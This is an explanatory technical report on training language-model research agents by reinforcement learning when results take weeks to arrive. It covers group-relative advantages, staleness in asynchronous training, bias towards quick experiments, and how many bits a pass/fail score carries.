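# Training research agents when feedback arrives only after weeks or months

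## How a research agent is trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, something outside the program scores the attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to teach mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer almost at once. Increasingly, they also use it to train agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. Research is harder to train for because a scientist may wait months to learn whether a change to an experiment was a good idea, and anyone who trains a model to do research faces the same wait.

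A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research steps with tools, over many actions. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives a question, forms an idea, implements an experiment, analyses the outcome and starts again. For each action, the model writes some reasoning and then a command, for instance to run a script. Software executes the command and appends the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next piece of reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on this loop, but the task is planning holidays in a simulated travel agency, not research.

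Agents of this kind already do sizeable pieces of work. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that proposed, coded, ran, interpreted and archived its own experiments on neural network design over dozens of iterations and hundreds of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that run such models). The paper studied how the agent behaved but did not train it to do better.

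### One round of training

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *policy* is the model, treated as a rule for choosing the next action. An *episode*, which many papers call a *rollout*, is one complete attempt at a task, from the start to the final score. A *reward* is a score that arrives during the episode or at its end, and the *return* at any moment is the sum of the rewards still to come. Some versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In older language-model training, an episode is one prompt and one response, so there is only one decision to reward. An agent takes many actions in an episode, and each changes what it sees next. If the only reward comes at the end, the undiscounted return at every action equals the final score.

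In each training round, the policy attempts a task several times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A test suite, a measurement or a judge scores each attempt, and the trainers convert each score into an *advantage*, which is how far the score is above or below the expected score. An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the choices in better-than-expected attempts more probable and those in worse ones less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

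The rule for the shift is the *policy gradient*. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, it reads

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here τᵢ is the i-th of n episodes, Aᵢ is its advantage, θ is the parameters, and π_θ(τᵢ) is the probability that the policy produces that episode. The term after Aᵢ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters would raise the probability of episode i fastest. The formula multiplies each direction by the episode's advantage and averages the results. An episode with an advantage of 2 therefore contributes twice as much to the average as it would with an advantage of 1, and a negative advantage reverses the direction of its contribution. The optimizer adds a small multiple of the average to θ.

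The formula doesn't require anyone to know why an episode scored well. That suits research, since the experiment can remain a black box that returns a number. The drawback is that this one number multiplies the whole episode, so in a run of 300 actions the decisive idea gets the same push as a pointless detour on the way to it. Working out which earlier decisions helped or hurt the score is called *credit assignment*, and the plain formula does this only by averaging over many episodes. Trainers can safely exclude only the text that the policy did not write. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, a paper on Alibaba's system for training agents on very long tasks, keep tool outputs as context but never train the model to produce them.

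### The group-relative advantage

An advantage needs an expectation to compare with. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the trainers multiply by the raw score. Every episode then gets a push upwards, bad ones included, and only the differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting an expected score removes much of this noise. Some methods obtain the expectation from a critic, a second model trained to predict the return. *Group-relative training* does without one: it scores several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group's own average. The best-known version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, a paper on training agents for long tasks, give the usual formula, which also divides by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread):

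$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

Rᵢ is the score of episode i. In practice, trainers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For example, if four attempts at one task score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.3.

| Episode | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
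| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

The update makes the fourth episode more likely and the other three less likely, with the largest decrease for the first. Advantages are relative to the group, so a score of 0.4 would have received a positive advantage among weaker attempts. Yang and colleagues skip the division by the spread and use the third column directly. This keeps the order within the group but changes the weight of one task against another, because dividing by the spread makes a group with bunched scores count as much as one with scattered scores.

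If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy, no matter how much time or compute it took to run.

Training requires many episodes. Wang and colleagues sample 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks for every update, so 48 updates take about 24,600 episodes. Over those 48 updates, their largest model's pass rate on NL2RepoBench, a test in which agents build whole software repositories from written specifications, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Trainers make such large numbers of episodes manageable by running them in parallel. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes a system that handles more than a thousand at once.

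Running experiments in parallel does not reduce the computation each one needs. Yang and colleagues point out that the writing part of an episode scales well because many episodes can share the same processors, while every experiment needs its own isolated machine and time to run, so in their account execution becomes the bottleneck as training grows. In the records collected in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), some 2,600 experiments on language models took more than 171,000 GPU-hours, or about 65 each.

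### The eight-week example

Suppose a research agent proposes changes to how developers pretrain a language model, the long first phase of training in which the model learns to predict text. It might propose a different mix of training data or a different arrangement of the network's layers. The developers can find out whether a change helps only by pretraining a full-scale model with it, which takes eight weeks. Five per cent of proposals succeed. The developers can get earlier signals from a small pretraining run, which finishes in a day, and from an experienced reviewer who reads the proposal. These numbers are invented for illustration.

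The *final result*, the outcome the developers care about, is whether the improvement holds at full scale. Either early signal could serve as a *proxy*, a quicker or cheaper measurement used in place of the final result. The word *horizon* can refer either to the number of actions in an episode or to the time it takes. This episode may involve few actions, since the agent might read, write code and settle on its proposal in an afternoon, but it takes a very long time because of the wait for the score.

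In one training round of this example, the trainers sample a group of eight proposals and score each one 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a 5% success rate, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, a figure Hu and colleagues also calculate. In about two groups out of three, then, the trainers wait eight weeks and the update is zero. In a group with exactly one success, that proposal gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, however close it came to succeeding.

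The closest real counterpart is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose improvements to the pretraining of a small language model with 124 million parameters. An automated system turned each written proposal into code and ran it on eight GPUs for 25 minutes, instead of eight weeks. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures prediction error on text held back from training, so a lower loss earned a higher reward. Proposals that failed to run scored 0. Each round used a group of 128 proposals, enough to occupy 1,024 GPUs at once.

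Over 68 rounds the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best proposal in each round showed no clear upward trend. The unmodified setup had a loss of 3.255, which would have earned a reward of about 0.31. So even after training, the average proposal, failures included, scored worse than changing nothing, and some of the gain probably came from fewer proposals failing to run. The proposals also became less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 were one of two simple modifications, and by the end 119 were. Si and colleagues add that ideas that win at this small scale may not carry over to larger models. The eight-week run is meant to test whether they do.

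Their experiment shows that the training loop works on real pretraining research when results come quickly. Sixty-eight rounds of 25-minute runs take little more than a day, but 68 rounds of eight-week runs would take more than ten years if each round waited for the one before. Trainers could overlap the rounds, but they would then update the policy with episodes from an older version of it.

### How long episodes last today

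Attempts in most published training sets for agents are far shorter than even the 25-minute runs. Hu and colleagues timed one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on about 100 tasks from each of several sets. They measured from the agent's first action to its last step, excluding machine setup and the final test.

| Training set | Tasks | Median minutes per episode | Mean minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
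| Endless Terminals | 3,300 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| SETA | 4,500 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| TMAX-15K | 14,600 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| CLI-Gym | 1,700 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| SWE-Smith | 50,100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| TEV-Gym | 1,170 | 12.4 | 14.8 |

Hu and colleagues built TEV-Gym, their own set, to have long tasks. The others consist of short terminal sessions and software repairs. A seventh set, Terminal-Universe, has no public tasks to time. These times come from one fast model outside training. A slower model would take longer on the same tasks, so the comparison between sets is more reliable than the minutes themselves. Some episodes labelled "long-horizon" are fairly short. For example, the episodes that Wu and colleagues' travel agents learned from before reinforcement learning averaged 9.2 tool calls.

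The longest training episodes with published timings are the repository-building runs of Wang and colleagues, which are software projects with no open research question. With a model of 122 billion parameters, an episode lasted 1.93 hours on average. Group-relative training needs every score in a group before it can compute any advantage, so it has to wait for the slowest of the 16 attempts, which took 2.96 hours on average. With Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, the slowest attempt ran for four hours or more on 61.1% of the tasks with complete timing records. On 38.2% of the tasks, the slowest attempt reached the time limit without producing a valid score and the system dropped it from training, so we don't know how long some of these attempts would have run.

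An agent can run for a week without waiting a week for feedback on any one decision. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that was still finding improvements to a small language model after a week. During that time, it ran many separate experiments under a strict time budget and received a result after each one.

A limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no published training run with episodes that last days. The search did not cover company announcements, news reports or laboratory science, and developers may well have run longer episodes without publishing them. The eight-week example is about 700 times as long as the 1.93-hour average.

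## Delayed, sparse, ambiguous and scarce results

The eight-week run returns one score, late and at great expense, and the score doesn't show which part of the proposal produced it. People often call all of these problems "delayed" or "sparse" reward. Pignatelli and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often confuse even those two terms. The confusion matters because a remedy for one problem can leave another unsolved. More machines allow more attempts, for example, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

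Five properties are worth keeping apart:

- *Delay in steps* is the number of actions between a decision and the score that depends on it.
- *Delay in calendar time* is how long the trainers wait for the score, whatever the agent does in the meantime.
- *Sparsity* means that few rewards arrive per episode. The extreme case is one score at the end.
- *Ambiguity* means that a result doesn't show what caused it, or whether the effect is real.
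- *Scarcity* means that the trainers can get only a few episodes, because each one costs a lot or because nobody can return to the starting point and try again.

Pignatelli and colleagues use "sparse" more narrowly, for tasks in which actions rarely affect the outcome. A task can be delayed without being sparse in this sense, since its actions may constantly affect the outcome but the effects appear later.

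The table applies the five properties to some familiar cases. The entries are rough, and a different setup would change some of them.

| Case | Delay in steps | Delay in calendar time | Sparse | Ambiguous | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, a computer playing itself | Dozens of moves | Negligible | Yes, one result per game | Partly: the result is certain, the losing move is not | No |
| Clinical trial of a drug | Small once the protocol is fixed | Years | Mostly | Little about whether the drug works, more about why | Yes |
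| Paper judged by later citations | Large: many choices before publication | Years | No, citations keep arriving | Very | Partly: old papers abound, but nobody can publish one afresh |
| Wet-lab experiment | Moderate | Days to months | Depends on the readings taken on the way | Often: a failure may come from a bad idea or a bad reagent | Yes |
| Eight-week run | Small | Eight weeks | Yes | Partly: one run, several changes at once | Yes |

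In chess, a mistake may decide the game forty moves before it ends, but a computer can immediately play again and average the results of millions of games. Citations are plentiful but, unlike chess results, they arrive slowly, and they reflect the popularity of a paper's subject and the fame of its authors as well as its quality.

Waiting longer can make a result clearer. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on the reactions of real users, who usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit.

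### Who gets the credit

Credit assignment gets harder as more steps separate an action from its reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in language models. It reports that a school-level maths problem takes one response of 200 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while an agent repairing software takes from 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. A turn is one response plus whatever the environment returns. The plain policy gradient applies one final score to all of these tokens.

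Calendar time doesn't have to add to this difficulty, because the policy-gradient formula doesn't depend on how much time has passed. If the trainers store each proposal with its full transcript, they can attach the score eight weeks later as accurately as they could after a minute. However, Pignatelli and colleagues note that most credit-assignment methods treat recent actions as the more likely causes, so an agent that spent the eight weeks tidying its files would get credit for the tidying. Ending the episode when the run starts prevents this.

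Ambiguity is more stubborn. To find out what one action contributed, the trainers would ideally restore the exact situation before it, try an alternative, and compare the results. In a simplified form of Zhang's notation, the contribution of action *a* compared with an alternative *a′* is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(a) - R(a') \;\big|\; \text{same state beforehand}\,\big]$$

where R(a) is the final score after taking *a*, and the average runs over the chance events that follow. Both branches must continue under the same policy and face the same scoring rule. Zhang shows that the average difference over many such pairs is then an unbiased estimate of Δ. The answer depends on the alternative, so an experiment can look valuable beside doing nothing and worthless beside a better experiment.

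A written record can't always replace a rerun. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that has a laboratory equivalent. Suppose a robot uses buffer A on humid days and buffer B on dry days, its log omits the humidity, and every experiment succeeds. If A works in all weather and B works only when it is dry, A is the better choice. If B works in all weather and A works only when it is humid, B is better. The log would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of the same data would never reveal which buffer is better.

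Even knowing what caused a failure doesn't settle whether the decision was bad. Zhang distinguishes poor choices from those made without information the agent had no way to get, and from actions that rightly gathered information even though the immediate outcome was negative. Most current methods ignore these distinctions. This is a serious gap for research agents, because a well-chosen experiment can refute the idea it was meant to test.

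### How many rounds fit in a year

If each round waits for the one before, an eight-week delay allows about 6.5 rounds a year (365 ÷ 56). Parallel hardware doesn't change that number. Launching 800 proposals at once instead of eight raises the expected number of successes from 0.4 to 40 and makes the update much less noisy. But all 800 proposals come from the same policy, so any proposal that builds on the first batch's results has to wait for the second batch.

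If the trainers overlapped the rounds by launching a batch every week, then after the first eight weeks they would make 52 updates a year. Each update would use proposals from a policy eight versions old, a problem known as *staleness*. The trainers would still have to wait eight weeks to see whether what the policy learned from one batch improved the results of another.

Stale results mislead because an advantage measures a choice against the old policy's average. The current policy may have a different average or may no longer make that choice. Many algorithms compensate with an *importance ratio*, the probability of a choice under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that made it. The ratio is 1 when that probability hasn't changed. Standard GRPO limits the ratio's influence to a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, so that no single old choice can dominate an update.

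Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure staleness as the number of policy updates between writing a token and training on it, averaged over the episode. They split it into two parts:

$$\text{staleness} = \underbrace{\text{updates while the agent was writing}}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{\text{updates between finishing and training}}_{\text{waiting}}$$

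In the weekly schedule, the agent spends almost all of its time waiting, since it writes its proposal in an afternoon. Li and colleagues reduce waiting by discarding surplus episodes when finished ones accumulate. That helps when the trainer is the bottleneck, as in their experiments, but it can't shorten a pretraining run.

In a controlled test directly relevant to the weekly schedule, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using only episodes that were at most a set number of updates old. Looser limits slowed early learning, most of all at a limit of eight updates. In a separate test, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tried when the number of updates per batch of attempts rose from 4 to 16.

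Staleness can also wreck a run outright. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models with plain GRPO and varied two settings: S, the number of updates between refreshes of the policy that generates attempts, and η, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Training collapsed, with an abrupt and severe drop in reward, once the product of the two passed a rough threshold. The largest stable learning rate therefore fell approximately as

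$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{S}$$

With ten times as many updates between refreshes, each update must be about a tenth the size. If the same law held for the eight-week run, making more updates during the wait would gain very little, because the total movement allowed before the next refresh would stay about the same. A smaller learning rate can also only postpone a collapse, so a long stretch of rising reward doesn't show that a run is stable.

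The threshold isn't fixed, though. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained models on mathematics with four refreshes over 4,096 updates, where the standard procedure used 1,024 refreshes over the same number of updates. Training with four refreshes matched or beat the standard procedure on four of five models. Performance levelled off early with the usual narrow band on the importance ratio, while with a much wider band it improved quickly and then collapsed. Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to below-average answers that the current policy had become very unlikely to write. Dropping those answers from the update let them keep the wide band.

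Four rounds of eight weeks take 32 weeks, which many developers could tolerate. But Tian and colleagues reduced the number of refreshes, not the number of attempts. Each of their rounds supplied fresh material for 1,024 updates. If each update used a single group of eight proposals, one round of the eight-week example would require 8,192 full-scale pretraining runs. Mathematics answers take little enough compute to generate in bulk, so trainers can run fewer rounds with more attempts in parallel. In the eight-week example, developers can't run enough attempts to do this, even if they can wait 32 weeks.

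How much staleness hurts also depends on the learning method. *Evolution strategies* make many random changes to a model's parameters, score each changed model, and move towards the changes that did well. Hoy, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* that accuracy on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell only slightly even when every score was stale. The method needs many evaluations, so it is a poor fit for expensive experiments. Cursor instead keeps its loop short. Jackson and colleagues release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, so the data comes from the current policy or one close to it.

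### Why quick experiments win

The weekly schedule was based on the assumption that every experiment takes eight weeks, but a real research agent can choose between a one-day pilot and a long run. In asynchronous training, the trainer updates on whatever results have come back, so this choice can bias learning towards quick experiments.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. In one text-classification task, the programs' average running time fell sharply during ordinary asynchronous training. The agent settled on a simple linear method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs did better.

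They explain the drift with a count. If the policy chooses action x with probability π(x), and x takes time Δt_x to run, then in a training period of length T the trainer receives about π(x)T/Δt_x samples of it. The total push on the policy from x is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\; A_x \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

Suppose the policy gives a one-minute program and a ten-minute program a probability of 10% each, and their advantages are 0.2 and 1.0. Over 600 minutes, the formula gives 60 samples of the quick program and 6 of the slow one. Multiplying by the advantages gives weights of 12 and 6, so the worse program is reinforced twice as strongly. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang multiply each update by the running time, which cancels the Δt in the denominator. The weights become 12 and 60, the same one-to-five ratio as the advantages. In practice, they divide each running time by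 the batch average to keep updates from becoming too large.

The count assumes that the policy's probabilities are shares of machine time. If each machine instead draws an action, runs it to the end and only then draws another, slow and quick actions come back in the proportions the policy chose, at least over a long period. Weighting by duration would then favour slow actions too much. The bias in such a system arises because time limits cut off slow attempts, trainers discard late results, and quick attempts come back first after every change of policy. The right correction therefore depends on how the system handles unfinished work.

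The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on another large language model, warns that training on attempts in the order they finish starts with too many short ones and may teach the model a false link between length and reward. The model's developers consider both length and staleness when choosing batches. Li and colleagues found that discarding the oldest episodes would remove hard problems first, because those take longest. They give less weight to an episode's generation age when the current policy is still about as likely to write the same text.

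Yang, He-Yueya and Liang tested their full method on 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of 75 Kaggle competitions. They picked tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid program in 128 tries. The agent wrote each solution in a single response, and training took one to three days per task on eight GPUs. The best of 128 programs from the trained model beat those from prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, by 22% on average. The full method also gave partial credit for unfinished programs and prompted the agent to improve earlier solutions, so the gain isn't due to duration weighting alone.

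When attempts were weighted by duration, the agent found slower and better programs than it did without the weighting. One example was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Average running times still tended to fall as training went on. Time limits may partly explain this, because an attempt that never returns a score can't be recovered by any weight. Weighting also has a drawback when durations differ widely. An eight-week run would count 56 times as much as a one-day pilot, and any luck in its result would be magnified by the same factor.

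### Can the trainers replay the task?

Group-relative training compares attempts from the same starting point, and the cleanest form of credit assignment restores an earlier state, so both require a task that the trainers can repeat. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls group-based methods such as GRPO "structurally mismatched" to settings with one attempt per task, since there are no other scores to compare with that attempt's score.

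In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning works well only when a task is "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if trainers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Coding qualifies because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project. Patel thinks models need grindable tasks because they learn so little from each attempt during training.

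Patel's main example is computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary websites and applications. It is easy to check whether an order went through or a tax return was filed, yet he sees much slower progress here than in coding and mathematics. He attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of repeating the same task many times. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them, and building faithful copies of popular applications takes a lot of labour. Patel acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of memory that video takes up. Because slow progress in this one field has several possible causes, it is weak evidence for any of them. But if his explanation is right, computer use should improve quickly once AI systems can build accurate copies of the applications.

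He then turns to tasks for which no copy is in sight, such as building a business, arguing a court case or winning an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can repeat the attempt thousands of times with small variations to isolate what worked. (Patel also doubts that skill from replayable tasks will carry over far enough, which is why he wants models to learn on the job.)

Composer is a partial counterexample. Jackson and colleagues can't restore a real user to an earlier state of mind, but they collect billions of tokens of interaction per training cycle and average over different users. Users kept the new version's edits 2.28% more often than the previous version's and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are modest gains on a model that had already trained mainly in simulated environments. Still, they show that many unrepeatable episodes can partly replace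 repeatable ones, though research rarely offers enough of them.

Research done entirely on computers passes Patel's test most easily. Trainers can copy a machine-learning experiment down to its code, data and starting parameters. *AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan, launch and repair such experiments over several days, with single runs lasting from hours to days. Parts of other sciences also pass. NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* lists training environments for searching the literature, analysing biological data and solving problems in molecular cloning, the copying of chosen pieces of DNA. A thousand agents can analyse the same dataset, though their findings are limited to what it contains.

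A wet laboratory can run many samples side by side, which gives the trainers roughly a group to compare. But each sample consumes material, and no two cell cultures start out exactly alike. A clinical trial is even harder to replay, because researchers can't return patients to their untreated state and have to recruit new ones. Researchers also can't repeat a paper's publication with the same readers, who have already seen it.

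The eight-week run can be replayed. Its developers could start a thousand identical copies, change one decision in each and check every result. They don't because each copy requires a full-scale pretraining run. Cheaper computing would make replaying the run more practical, but it would do little to help replay a clinical trial.

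## How much one finished project can teach

When the eight-week run ends, the developers find out whether one proposal held up at full scale. If they record only pass or fail, they have waited two months for very little information. From this it seems to follow that long episodes teach a model too little to be worth their cost. The argument has three premises:

1. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information.
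2. A longer episode spreads that bit over more computation.
3. The number of bits a model receives limits what it can learn.

A bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord is confident about the first two premises but much more cautious about the third.

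### From three bits a token to one bit a month

Ord starts with pretraining, in which a model predicts the next token of a text and is then given the correct one. Identifying one token in GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the correct token provides about 11 bits of new information, and once the model can also use the preceding text, it provides only a few. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

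For maths problems, Ord uses DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per competition problem and whose later version wrote about 23,000. One pass/fail mark at the end therefore gives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, he uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded about half the time on METR tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens per attempt, so a pass/fail mark gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

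| Kind of training | Most bits per token | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 3 | – |
| Reasoning problems | Under 0.0001 | Over 30,000 times less |
| Long agent tasks | Under 0.000001 | Over 3 million times less |

Ord rounds the last ratio to about a million, which is sensible because it rests on a guess. He also quotes Steve Newman, another writer on AI, who says of month-long projects that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

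Tokens are a poor measure of the resources research uses, though. The agent in the eight-week example might write its whole proposal in 100,000 tokens. By Ord's measure, that would make the project ten times as informative per token as a long agent task, even though each result requires a full-scale pretraining run lasting two months. GPU-hours are a better unit here, and the eight-week run is far less informative per GPU-hour than the long agent task.

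Text can't always teach the same lesson, even at three bits per token, so the comparison with pretraining is also less damaging than it looks. Dwarkesh Patel, who makes an information argument similar to Ord's, points out that even where the internet contains instructions for a task, it lacks the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

### What a pass or fail mark carries

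One bit is the most that a pass/fail mark can carry on average, and it carries that much only when the agent succeeds half the time. Patel gives the general formula, which is the entropy of a yes/no outcome. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an episode carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At the 5% success rate of the eight-week example, this comes to 0.29 bits, and at 1% it comes to about 0.08. The average falls because failures are so predictable. At a 5% success rate, a failure carries only 0.07 bits, while a success carries 4.3. So a single rare success can be worth well over one bit, but the developers have to pay for about 19 failures to get it.

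At low success rates, a model learns much more from seeing the right answer than from a pass/fail mark. It learns −log₂ p bits each time, which is 4.3 bits when the success rate p is 5%. Patel argues that this gap matters more than a graph of the formula suggests. He assumes that raising the success rate tenfold takes about as much computation from 1 in 100,000 as from 1 in 1,000. A model that started from nothing would then spend most of its training at success rates where pass/fail marks carry almost no information. Developers avoid this by starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, which already succeeds sometimes at many tasks.

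In the eight-week example, the developers would complete 52 attempts a year, with eight attempts in each of 6.5 rounds. At 0.29 bits per attempt, they would receive at most 15 bits a year.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Group-relative training gets even less out of rare successes than the entropy formula allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all G attempts in a group fail with probability

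$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^G$$

For eight proposals with a 5% success rate, this gives the 66% from the eight-week example. With a 1% success rate, it gives 92%.

Because all the scores in such a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the update changes nothing, however large the learning rate.

The failures may still differ in useful ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines eight failed attempts at one problem by a model that could run code. Four used their whole budget of 8,192 tokens without running anything, and a fifth hit the limit after one failed call. The other three ran code until they had no turns left, then submitted a program with flawed logic. A supervisor would give different advice for the two kinds of failure, but group-relative training treats all eight attempts the same, so the model learns nothing from them.

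Whole training runs can fail this way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one in which the task was far too hard for the model, and the average reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Checking beforehand whether any group contained both successes and failures would have taken little compute and revealed the problem. A milder version can develop during training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups produced no gradient at the worst point of one run.

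Real tasks also vary in difficulty, and *I-SDPO* (2026) notes that the share of groups in which every attempt fails then has to be averaged over tasks. This share is higher than the average success rate suggests. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but about 72% of groups of eight attempts now fail completely.

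The obvious remedy is to sample more. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, samples extra tasks and drops every group whose attempts all failed or all succeeded. This keeps the updates useful, but trainers must still run the attempts they discard. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) adds that a fixed group size makes DAPO discard hard tasks repeatedly, which biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty. Its method gives hard tasks more attempts instead.

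*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts it takes, on average, to get at least one success and one failure on the same task:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

The table puts the three calculations together.

| Success rate | Most bits per attempt, on average | Groups of eight that all fail | Attempts needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 3 |
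| 20% | 0.72 | 17% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% | 10 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% | 20 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% | 100 |

Twenty attempts at a maths problem are trivial to run, but in the eight-week example they are twenty full-scale pretraining runs, which together yield a single usable comparison. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that a model must succeed about 18% to 82% of the time for at least 80% of its groups to be mixed. The success rate in the eight-week example is far outside that range.

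Trainers can also compare scores with a fixed number instead of the group's average, an option that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions. A group in which every proposal fails then produces an update, but the update only makes those eight proposals less likely. It doesn't indicate which of the many other possible proposals would have worked.

When a success does arrive, the update it produces can be too large. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a rare success an advantage of about √((1−p)/p), where p is the share of successes in the group. One success in a hundred gets an advantage of almost 10, compared with 2.65 for one in eight. Patel describes the result as long stretches with almost no information and then a giant spike.

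### How much of the result do trainers have to throw away?

The one-bit limit depends on how trainers score the run and on which algorithm they use. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI researcher John Schulman derives the limit from the policy gradient itself. Each episode's contribution to the update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction depends only on the model and on what it wrote, both of which the trainers had before the score came in. Only the advantage can therefore tell the model anything new about what earns a reward, and

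$$I(\text{update};\,\text{reward rule}) \le H(\text{advantage}) \le \log_2 B$$

where I is the information that the update carries about the reward rule and B is the number of different values the advantage can take. Two values allow one bit, and sixteen allow four.

A graded score therefore raises the limit. The eight-week run produces a validation loss, which the developers don't have to reduce to pass or fail. They may also be able to give graded rewards for progress before the run ends. Ord raises this objection to his own argument, noting that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

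Noise reduces how much each attempt can teach. Suppose the full-scale test is wrong one time in ten, because of luck in the run or a flawed comparison. At a 5% success rate, the information per attempt falls by more than half, from 0.29 bits to about 0.12. Most apparent successes would also be false, because 9.5% of all proposals would fail but look like successes, while only 4.5% would succeed and be recognised.

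Schulman stresses that the limit isn't fundamental to reinforcement learning, because an algorithm that also trains the model to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each episode. Eight weeks of pretraining produce a long record of measurements, warnings and crashes, but the policy gradient uses that record only through the final score. Patel similarly points out that an entrepreneur starting a second company has learned a great deal from the first, and very little of it came from whether the company succeeded or failed. Written feedback on a failed project is one way to give a model some of that experience.

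The first premise therefore holds when developers train agents with pass/fail scores and ordinary policy gradients, as many now do, but it doesn't hold for finished projects in general.

### Few bits, but the right ones

The third premise is the weakest. If the number of bits determined how much a model could learn, reinforcement learning on language models should barely work, but in practice it works very well.

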